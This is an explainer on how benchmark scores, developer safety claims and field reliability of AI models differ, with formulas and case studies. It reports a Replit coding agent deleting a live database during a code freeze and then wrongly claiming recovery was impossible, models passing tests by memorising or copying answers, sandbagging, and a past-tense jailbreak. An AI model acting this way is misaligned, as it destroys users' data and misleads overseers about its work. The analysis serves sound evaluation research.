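# Measured capability, claimed safety and field reliability of AI models

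## What is the difference between capability, claimed safety and reliability in use?

Three kinds of evidence help show whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model is fit for a job. Its measured capability is what it achieved on specified tasks under specified test conditions. A safety claim is a statement, usually by the developer, that a model or system will not cause a given harm, or that the risk is below a given level. Field reliability is how consistently a deployed system does its job, and how badly it fails, under its actual conditions of use. Buyers, journalists and officials often infer one from another. For example, they take an exam score as a reason to trust a medical chatbot, or a first year without reported incidents as proof that a product is safe.

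In the summer of 2025, the capability, claimed safety and reliability in use of one product were all on public record. Replit sells a platform on which an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, builds and publishes applications from plain-language requests. Users call this "vibe coding". Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, tried it that July. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) quotes his early posts, in which he said he had built a prototype in a few hours and was delighted with it. Within about a week, the agent had deleted his application's live database. SaaStr's own account put the loss at 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent had kept changing code during a declared freeze, despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Its replies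 then ruled out recovery, but Lemkin tried anyway and got the data back, Fortune (2025) reported.

The measured capability behind this agent was high. The Stack, a trade publication, named the underlying models as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from Anthropic. *Claude 4*, Anthropic's launch announcement of May 2025, calls Opus 4 the best coding model in the world and reports a score of 72.5% on SWE-bench. This benchmark compares models on a fixed set of tasks in which they have to repair real faults in open-source software. In the same announcement, Replit praises the model's precision on complex changes across several files.

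Replit also made a safety claim, advertising its service as "The safest place for vibe coding". Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, dates a Replit post with nearly that title to 15 May 2025. According to Plushcap's summary, Replit was sandboxing the agent at the operating-system level, restricting what it could access on the machine so that it would not accidentally erase key files. The loss two months later came through database commands, so the sandbox may still have protected files as intended.

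So the score can be correct, the sandbox can work as Replit designed it, and the customer can still lose his data. How much more the case shows is debatable. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin never published his full prompts, that "production" was an overstatement for a quick trial project, and that Replit's documentation did describe the rollback. Those points shift some of the blame to the user, but they do little to protect the next user who hasn't read the documentation, and Replit was courting customers with no coding skills. A more serious limitation is that one incident can't establish a failure rate. That would also require the number of sessions in which an agent could have destroyed a database, which none of the accounts gives.

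| | Question it answers | Who usually produces the evidence | What the evidence looks like | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | What can the model do on these tasks, under these conditions? | Developers, benchmark authors, outside testers | Benchmark scores | Whether it succeeds every time, on other tasks, or inside another company's product |
| Claimed safety | Will the system cause this harm, or is the risk below this level? | Mostly the developer | Test results, descriptions of safeguards, assurances to customers | Whether the tests would have caught the harm, and harms that nobody named |
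| Field reliability | How consistently does the deployed system do its job, and how badly does it fail? | Operators and users; journalists after an accident | Usage logs, failure counts, incident reports | The failure rate, if nobody knows the exposure; whether the record survives a change of model or setting |

Capability and reliability in use are measured, while claimed safety is a statement by the developer. It may be only a slogan, or the developer may support it with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

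### What engineers mean by reliability and safety

Engineers distinguished reliability from safety long before coding agents existed. Leveson's system safety textbook, *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. It defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses, and a system can have either property without the other.

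Leveson's main example is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs generated spurious signals when they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a touchdown, as its requirements prescribed, and shut off the engines, so the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, but the designers had not thought through how the two would interact. A whole system can also meet its requirements and still be unsafe. A chemical plant may produce on schedule for years while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood, because its managers measure it by output.

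Equipment can also be safe but unreliable. Engineers design some equipment to fail into a safe state, so it can break down often without hurting anyone. Safety and reliability can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank goes longer between failures, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage. Coding agents involve a similar trade-off. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after a series of database queries came back empty. An agent that stopped and waited for a person whenever it got such an unexpected result would destroy fewer databases, but it would also finish fewer jobs.

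*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives shorter definitions, which computer scientists still cite. Reliability is "continuity of correct service", and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Both are part of dependability, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Field reliability is closer to dependability than to reliability in the paper's sense, because it includes how badly a system fails as well as how often.

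The two accounts disagree about a case like the Mars lander. For Leveson, software that meets its requirements has not failed, however bad the requirements are. Avižienis and colleagues say a system can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe what it was for. This difference matters a good deal for AI because nobody writes a full specification for a general-purpose model. Leveson points out that there can be no failure without requirements, stated or assumed. Anyone measuring a chatbot's field reliability therefore has to define its job first, and two people who define it differently will count different failures in the same logs.

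### Capable but erratic, safe but weak

A model can likewise be capable without being reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 independent experts helped to produce, describes the abilities of current models as "jagged". For example, a model that solves hard mathematics problems can lose much of its accuracy when someone adds an irrelevant detail to the question, and a pop-up advertisement can derail an agent in the middle of a task. The report's evidence ends before December 2025, and newer models will have overcome some of these particular lapses, but the general point does not depend on them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which cites the Replit deletion as one of its motivating cases, treats reliability as independent of raw capability. A very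 capable system can be unreliable, and a weaker one, even a pocket calculator, can be highly reliable within its range.

They also use "safety" narrowly, to mean a limit on how much damage an agent does when it goes wrong in ordinary work. This definition excludes deliberate attacks and the question of whether a model has acceptable values. A developer's safety claim may cover either of those and leave out accidental damage, so two documents can both report on "safety" but cover entirely different subjects.

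Some AI systems are safe only because they are not capable enough to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of late 2025 lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. This is reassuring, but it does not show what such a system would do if it had those capabilities, and testers have to check again for each stronger model.

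A less capable system is not always safer. Leveson describes a driver who brakes too late to avoid the car in front. The brakes worked as reliably as ever, but avoiding a crash required more than they were designed to deliver. Similarly, a model that gives a nurse the same inadequate answer every time would be reliable but unsafe.

### Models and systems

Developers usually report capability under a model's name. This is convenient because thousands of customers use the same model, and a fair comparison between two models requires keeping everything else the same. But a benchmark score also depends on choices made by the testers. To test an agent, they must choose a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They also decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to bring out a model's best performance.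 Strong elicitation makes sense when testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because a weak attempt would understate the danger. The resulting score is a poor guide to how well the model will perform for customers in ordinary use.

Field reliability depends on the setting in which a model is used as well as on the model itself. Avižienis and colleagues tie any specification of dependability to a given "use environment", which includes the users, administrators, infrastructure, outside services and intruders. Much of what went wrong at Replit was in this environment. SaaStr had not realised that development work and live data shared a single database. The platform could not enforce a code freeze. The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which may be why its replies about recovery were wrong.

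The repairs fit this reading because they all change the system around the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". Fortune reported that he announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch the code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy. With this restriction, the same model can do much less harm, even if it is just as likely to blunder. SaaStr still doubted that the changes amounted to an enforceable freeze.

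Leveson concludes that safety is a property of systems and that nobody can establish it one component at a time. A component that worked well in one system can also cause a failure in another. Guidance software that had worked well on the Ariane 4 rocket led to the destruction of the first Ariane 5 because it did not suit the new rocket's flight path. An AI model becomes part of a new system every time another company builds a product on it.

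Reliability in use also depends on the model's propensity, which is what it tends to do rather than what it is able to do. Benchmarks of skill don't measure this. The models behind Replit's agent were surely able to leave a database alone, but no score for repairing software could show whether they would do so on the ninth day of a long project, when queries were coming back empty.

When developers release a model, they report its test results and safety assessment in a document called a system card. Capability scores and safety claims are published together and sometimes rest on the same tests. System cards contain little about field reliability because few people have used the model at release.

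### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues say that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. They call this the "evaluation gap" and give three reasons for it.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named for, which is a failure of construct validity. In a multiple-choice test, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. The questions may also have been in its training data, a problem that most developers do not track or disclose. Models can also perform worse in a test than in other settings. Researchers call this sandbagging and have observed it in experiments. Some dangerous abilities are also hard to test because a proper test would mean prompting the model to do dangerous work.

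Bengio and colleagues also argue that benchmark performance, even taken at face value, does not establish how models will behave with real users. They cite a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable originals. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment. The study supports the slightly weaker claim that standard benchmarks can miss such errors, since the researchers found them with other tests. A second study, in a medical setting, gives more direct evidence about real use. Models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions.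 Bengio and colleagues do not report how many answers were unsafe or ambiguous, so their account shows that the problem occurs but not how often.

The last reason is that no one can foresee every way a general-purpose system will fail, because no one can foresee every use. For example, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers have got round that training by putting the requests in the past tense. Testers can check for such a trick once someone has found it, but a safety claim made before then would have been wrong, though sincere.

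Tests tend to overstate how useful a model will be. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant work into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Tests can also understate how dangerous a model is, because it may do worse in the test than it would elsewhere, and because results vary so much with the prompt that testers can seldom show with high confidence that a model is unable to do something. A company thinking of buying a model should therefore mark a good score down, while an official assessing whether a model is dangerous has to allow for the possibility that a low score is too low.

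## What does a benchmark score show about what a model can do?

A benchmark score shows what share of a fixed set of tasks a model completed in one test set-up, according to one grader. Any broader claim about the model is an inference. The 72.5% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 depends on both the model and the testers' choice of tasks, prompt, scaffold, number of attempts and grader. Other reasonable choices would have given a different score, sometimes a very different one.

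### From a model to a published score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used edition of SWE-bench, consists of 500 bugs that programmers had already fixed in twelve public Python projects. The model receives the original bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch. The patch passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django, and that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. The bugs are mostly small and well-defined because the benchmark's creators kept only fixes that came with new tests, and reviewers then removed the vaguer reports. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can make small fixes in well-known Python code, but weaker evidence that it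 can design new software or work in a company's private code. It also doesn't show whether a project's maintainers would accept the patches.

Next, testers write a prompt. Its wording matters less than it used to, at least on simple tests. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions at graduate level. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, compared four public programs for administering it. Each worded the prompt differently, and their default settings for randomness also differed. When Epoch AI varied the wording and the randomness for one open model, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. Chance can easily produce gaps of that size with so few questions. If the questions are treated as a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 77% has a standard error of √(0.77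 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points, and a 95% interval from roughly 71% to 83%. A two-point lead on a test this short is therefore very weak evidence that one model knows more science than another.

The scaffold has a much larger effect when the model works as an agent. Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. The scaffold determines how the model sees files, which editing tools it has and whether it gets a warning when its code contains an error. In their own runs, Brand and Denain found that some models often could not call the tools at all, and each such run counted as a failure.

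This problem persists in newer models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles in which a model has to work out the rules for itself. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the score fell to 62.7% with the benchmark's standard scaffold. The higher score relied on an adapter for OpenAI's models that preserves the model's reasoning state, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Both figures are legitimate. The lower one is suited to comparing models, and the higher one shows what Astra can do at its best. A chart is misleading if it compares one developer's best case with another's standard run.

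Testers then have to reach the model, usually through a provider that hosts it. Many providers host the same open models, and some do it better than others. Epoch AI ran the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch AI's chart of the results, with scores of around 80% at the best providers and below 40% at the worst. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then counted technical errors as wrong answers, which it does not normally do in its published rankings. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. The low scores at those providers do not reflect weaker scientific knowledge in the model, although customers would have met the same failures. The choice of software interface can also change a score. MiniMax,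 another Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points between two interfaces to its own model on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

The meaning of a score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems (13%), but not all the same ones, so together they solved eight (17%). If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, two runs should have solved about 23%, from the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k. The lower figure suggests that GPT-5 Pro could solve a few of the problems fairly reliably and had little chance at most of the others. Some scaffolds make several attempts and submit the best one without showing the user the rest, which raises both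 the score and the cost.

Finally, a score depends on how the answers are marked. Multiple-choice tests are often marked by a short program that searches the output for a letter, and it can miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. In April 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, began to accept answers phrased as "The best answer is A". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the company's overall index for Meta's Llama 4 Scout then rose from 36 to 43, while the index for its sister model, Maverick, rose by one point. Neither model had changed, so the grading error had lowered Scout's score far more than Maverick's.

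### Construct validity

Even if testers get all of this right, a benchmark can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the property it is named for. Psychologists developed the idea because they cannot observe traits such as personality directly. Reasoning can't be observed directly either, so the designers of a reasoning benchmark have to define reasoning, find tasks that require it, choose how to mark them and then justify treating the marks as a measure of reasoning.

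*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well authors do this. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model then screened out papers that did not introduce a benchmark of model abilities. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the rest, kept 445, and answered 21 questions about each, covering the definition, tasks, scoring and claims.

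Almost every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested or had no agreed meaning, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of people in an invented conversation. About 38% drew on human exams and other existing sources, and 12% took their tasks only from easily available datasets. Only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, and only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

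The choice of tasks in a test can mislead even when nobody intends it to. For example, mathematics exams that pupils take without calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on such an exam may still make mistakes with larger numbers, which the exam doesn't test.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the property they want to measure, including what they leave out, and avoid also testing other skills, such as obeying a strict answer format. They should sample tasks that represent the whole range, explain the limits of any data they reuse, and keep some tasks private in case the rest leak into training data. They should also report statistical uncertainty, study the errors that models make, and explain how the tasks support the claim. Applying these standards to GSM8K, a well-known set of primary-school mathematics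 problems, the reviewers consider it a generally valid test of such problems, though leaks have probably raised its scores over time. They see less support for treating it as a test of logical reasoning in general.

The percentages are shares of papers, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper includes no argument that it is. The review also stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some of those featured most in product launches. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately. A difference of a few percentage points wouldn't change the general finding, though, and the shortage of real-world tasks matters most for predicting performance in the field.

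Could statistics supply the missing evidence? Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to infer abilities from the pattern of scores across many tests. The data covered 4,395 open models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, ranging from logic puzzles to sarcasm. Models that did well on one set tended to do well on others, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Psychologists faced with such a pattern usually fit a factor model:

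B = LF + E

Here B is the table of scores, F contains each model's unobserved abilities, L gives how much each test depends on each ability, and E is error specific to a test, such as trouble with its format. Fitting the standard model to these data produced one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tests shared. This factor looks like general intelligence, but it also correlated with each model's parameter count, so it may largely reflect size.

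Kearns therefore let size (n) influence the abilities directly and replaced F with a term in log n. After a further adjustment for lucky guesses, the dominant factor split into three main ones, which Kearns associates with simple counting and parsing, intuitions about meaning, and keeping track of several steps. To test whether these abilities did more than redescribe the data, Kearns used them to predict scores on questions left out of the fit. The new model beat the leading alternative on 12 of the 19 sets and had a lower average error (1.16 against 1.47), but the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). Kearns regards the estimated abilities as construct valid. That seems premature, since chance could account for the better predictions and all the questions were artificial. The warning about size is better supported, namely that scores on a group of benchmarks can be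 correlated even if the benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named for.

### Leaks, broken tasks and saturation

Test questions can accidentally get into training data because developers train models on enormous amounts of public text and code. Researchers call this contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to contamination because anyone can read the original repairs online.

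OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a direct check of whether models had seen the benchmark's tasks before. For each task, GPT-5 questioned another model for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details that the model could know only from training. The tested models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all reproduced original repairs or exact wording for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a fault and its repair when given only the task's identification number.

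The same audit examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function name that the fault report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three faults, but the report described only one. About 82 tasks were flawed, which is 16% of the whole benchmark even if the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound. The year before, Brand and Denain had inspected 40 of the hardest tasks and estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%.

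The two defects push scores in opposite directions, which can make a score very hard to interpret. A broken task lowers the score of a competent model that has never seen the answer, but a model that has memorized the answer can pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one case its written reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes. Those 31 tasks account for about six points on this benchmark, as much as the best published score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Earlier models may have passed some of those tasks in the same way, so contamination may not explain the whole rise, but the scores don't show how much of it came from better programming.

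OpenAI advised developers to move to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew the advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of the tests are too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. The best pass rate on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed a fair number of those, through lax tests, lucky guesses or some knowledge of the answers.

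Models can also find answers during the test itself. The small coding model IQuest-Coder beat much larger rivals on SWE-bench because it read future repairs in the project's complete history, which was included in the test environment. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from such histories. Finding and using these solutions takes some skill, but it was scored as software repair.

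Keeping questions private protects against leaks, but the answer keys can still be wrong. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by professional mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the changelog, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. A model loses marks for correct answers when the key is wrong, so the corrections raised scores. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the models' ranking stayed broadly the same.

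FrontierMath is now also a good example of saturation, when the best models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them. On Tier 4, its hardest part, Gemini 3 Pro held the record with 19% until GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the corrected version. Only a small part of this extraordinary result is due to the corrected answers. But the next model can score at most two points higher, however much better it is at mathematics.

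Scores also depend on how hard the problems are, so a model that saturates one benchmark can score near zero on another in the same field. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored 0%.

### Choosing which score to publish

Developers usually test many versions of a model before release, and they decide which results the public sees. The best-known case involves LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second there in April 2025. Meta acknowledged that it had entered an "experimental chat version", and the downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

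The Decoder described the experimental model's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for style, the model dropped to fifth. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please human voters. Meta denied a separate allegation that it had trained on test questions. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The fall from second to 32nd exaggerates the gap, because many models on the list had nearly equal scores. But Meta had attached one model's result to another model's name, which no statistical adjustment can correct.

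Developers can gain an advantage on a leaderboard by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private models from Meta on Chatbot Arena before the Llama 4 release. To show the effect of this selection, they entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference was probably luck, but a developer could still have gained from it by publishing only the higher score.

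The advantage grows with the number of entries. A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a standard error of about 10, and the best of 27 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about two standard errors above the mean. A developer could expect to gain around 20 points by entering 27 identical models, and more if the versions differed. This calculation doesn't establish what Meta gained, since Singh and colleagues could not see its private scores. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with Meta on the same site. Their experiment with identical copies is still persuasive, because it doesn't rely on anyone's account of Meta's motives.

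### Why a low score is poor evidence of inability

A model that solves a new problem, without a leaked answer and under a sound grader, has shown that it can solve that problem. A failure shows much less, because the model may lack the ability, the scaffold may not suit it, the provider may have cut off its answer, or the grader may have rejected a correct one. Testers call it under-elicitation when they get less from a model than it could deliver.

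A benchmark score can fall far short of what a model can do. Brand and Denain measured 33% for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified with their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different scaffold. An official who had only the first figure would have badly underestimated the model, even though the testers had not been careless. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives similar reasons why OpenAI's own results may differ from independent ones: OpenAI may have used a stronger internal scaffold, allowed its models more computation, or tested them on a different subset of the problems.

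The 3% score on the unsolved Erdős problems has the same limitation. It fairly measures what GPT-6 Astra did with $300 per problem, a fixed scaffold and no human help, but the model might solve more with a larger budget or a mathematician to guide it.

Testers learn more from a model's failures when they vary the scaffold, allow more attempts and read the transcripts. If a model keeps misusing a tool, better software may be enough to fix the problem, whereas persistent misunderstanding of the task points to a gap in the model's ability. Repeated trials can also reveal abilities that a single run would miss, because a model may solve a problem only rarely. Even thorough testing leaves some doubt, since a model might deliberately underperform.

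### What benchmarks compare well

Benchmarks can go wrong in many ways, but practical achievements are also flawed evidence of what a model can do. When a developer announces that its model has solved a famous open problem, the public seldom learns how many other problems the model failed on, what the attempts cost or how much help people gave. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". A benchmark supplies the denominator because its designers fix the problems in advance, give every model the same budget and report all the results, including the zeros. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that none of this removes contamination.

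Benchmarks are therefore most useful for comparing models under the same conditions. Many errors affect all the tested models about equally, which is why FrontierMath's ranking held up after 42% of its problems were corrected. Errors that affect some models more than others, like the answer format that lowered Llama 4 Scout's score by seven points, distort comparisons more.

Epoch AI found that the scores developers report on GPQA Diamond match those from independent runs, so developers' own numbers are not always inflated. The test is simple to administer, so differences in set-up have little effect on the results.

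Combining many tests helps further, because a quirk of one benchmark then counts for less. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes its Capabilities Index as a model fitted to 59 benchmarks, with scores for 264 AI models. Llama 4 Maverick ranked 15th on this index among the 101 models tracked at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. That rank is a fairer description of the model than either of its placings on LMArena, which measured how much visitors liked its answers.

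A model can also lead an overall index but be worse than a rival at the tasks a buyer needs. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee ranks GPT-6 Astra first overall with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable scored 167. If those software benchmarks resemble its work, a company that chose a coding assistant by the overall ranking would have picked the wrong model. Its most useful benchmark may be a private set of its own past tasks, run through the scaffold and provider it intends to use.

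## Does a high score mean that a model works every time?

Even a score on exactly the right tasks is an average, and two agents with the same average can behave very differently. An erratic agent might have a 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task, while a steady agent always solves the same 90% of tasks and always fails the rest. Both would score about 90% on a benchmark, so a buyer who sees only the score can't tell them apart.

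Repeating each task separates them. Besides pass@k, which needs only one success in k attempts, testers can calculate pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Over eight attempts, the erratic agent gets:

pass@8 = 1 − 0.1^8 ≈ 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 43%

For the steady agent both figures are 90%, because repeating a task changes nothing.

Among agents with a 90% average, the erratic one has the lowest possible pass^8 and the highest possible pass@8. Real agents fall somewhere between the two. METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So it solved about 67% of these tasks at least once, but only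 about 33% every time.

For most jobs the steady agent is easier to deploy. If an airline finds that it always mishandles group bookings, staff can take those over and leave everything else to the agent. The erratic agent's failures don't fall into a category that staff could take over. A request that went through on Monday may fail on Tuesday, and a job of eight consecutive tasks finishes without a fault only 43% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five. Customers in the same position can therefore get different decisions, which is bad for the airline's reputation and may bring legal trouble.

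The erratic agent becomes the better choice when results are easy to check and a failed attempt does no damage. A programmer with a good set of tests can let it try again until it succeeds, which takes about 1.1 attempts per task on average, while the steady agent will never solve the tenth task. Taking the majority answer from three independent runs would also raise the erratic agent from 90% to 97% and leave the steady agent at 90%. Real runs may not be independent, though. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Retries and votes also can't recover a refund that the agent has already paid out.

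### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries assess critical equipment, and found that none of them relies only on an average success rate. The team drew four dimensions of reliability from these industries' practices. Consistency means that an agent behaves the same way under the same conditions. Robustness means that it copes when conditions change, and predictability means that its stated confidence is a good guide to whether it has succeeded. Safety means that its failures do limited damage. The team measures these dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

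The main measure of consistency is outcome consistency. Testers run each of T tasks several times and record the share of successes on task t, written p̂_t. Then:

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The erratic agent therefore has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and the steady agent has 1. A test with few runs per task would slightly overstate the erratic agent's consistency, because some tasks would come out the same way every time by luck. With five runs per task, its expected score is 0.71.

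The study's preprint had a faulty version of this formula, which gave zero to every task with mixed results. A task with four successes in five runs scored the same as a coin toss, whereas the correct formula gives it 0.36. Four readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website with the study's results. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has the correct formula, but consistency scores quoted from the preprint are too low. Two further metrics measure whether an agent takes the same kinds of action from run to run, and whether it takes them in the same order. Another measures how much its costs vary.

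For robustness, testers change something that shouldn't matter and see how much accuracy survives. If Acc_0 is the accuracy with the original instructions and Acc_para the accuracy with paraphrases, prompt robustness is:

R_prompt = min(Acc_para / Acc_0, 1)

An agent whose success rate drops from 80% to 60% when customers word their requests differently scores 0.75, which is the second rate divided by the first. The same ratio applies to injected faults, such as a tool that times out, and to changes in data format. The ratio compares only overall success rates, so an agent that failed on a completely different set of tasks after the rewording could still score 1.

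Predictability depends on how confident the agent says it is. To measure calibration, testers group the N results into bins by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence, c̄_b, with its actual success rate, ȳ_b, weighting by the number of results in the bin, n_b:

P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

A well-calibrated agent that claims 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success carried a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two qualities. With c_i for the confidence on task i, and y_i equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is:

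P_Brier = 1 − (1/T) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

If the erratic and the steady agent both report 90% confidence on every task, each is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.91, but the reported confidence doesn't help an operator decide which results to check. If the steady agent learned to recognise the tasks it can't do, and reported 0% confidence on those and 100% on the rest, its Brier score would rise to 1. An operator could then send the tasks marked 0% to a person.

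The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a rule violation and the average severity of the violations. Low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but report safety separately, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

### The experiment

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The GAIA set they used has 165 questions, which an agent answers by browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In the airline part of tau-bench, the agent deals with a simulated customer and a database, and can change bookings or issue refunds.

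The protocol called for five runs of every task. The team set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, to reduce randomness in the output. GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task. In other runs, tools failed with a probability of 0.2, or their names and data formats changed. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the transcripts for violations.

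Both benchmarks needed repairs. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so the study uses the remaining 26. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the verified ones, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google. Its predictability score also rose, from 0.56 to 0.78, because a wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent look overconfident. On GAIA, the agents could cheat because they had access to a directory containing the correct answers, and some went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The team closed these loopholes before producing the final results.

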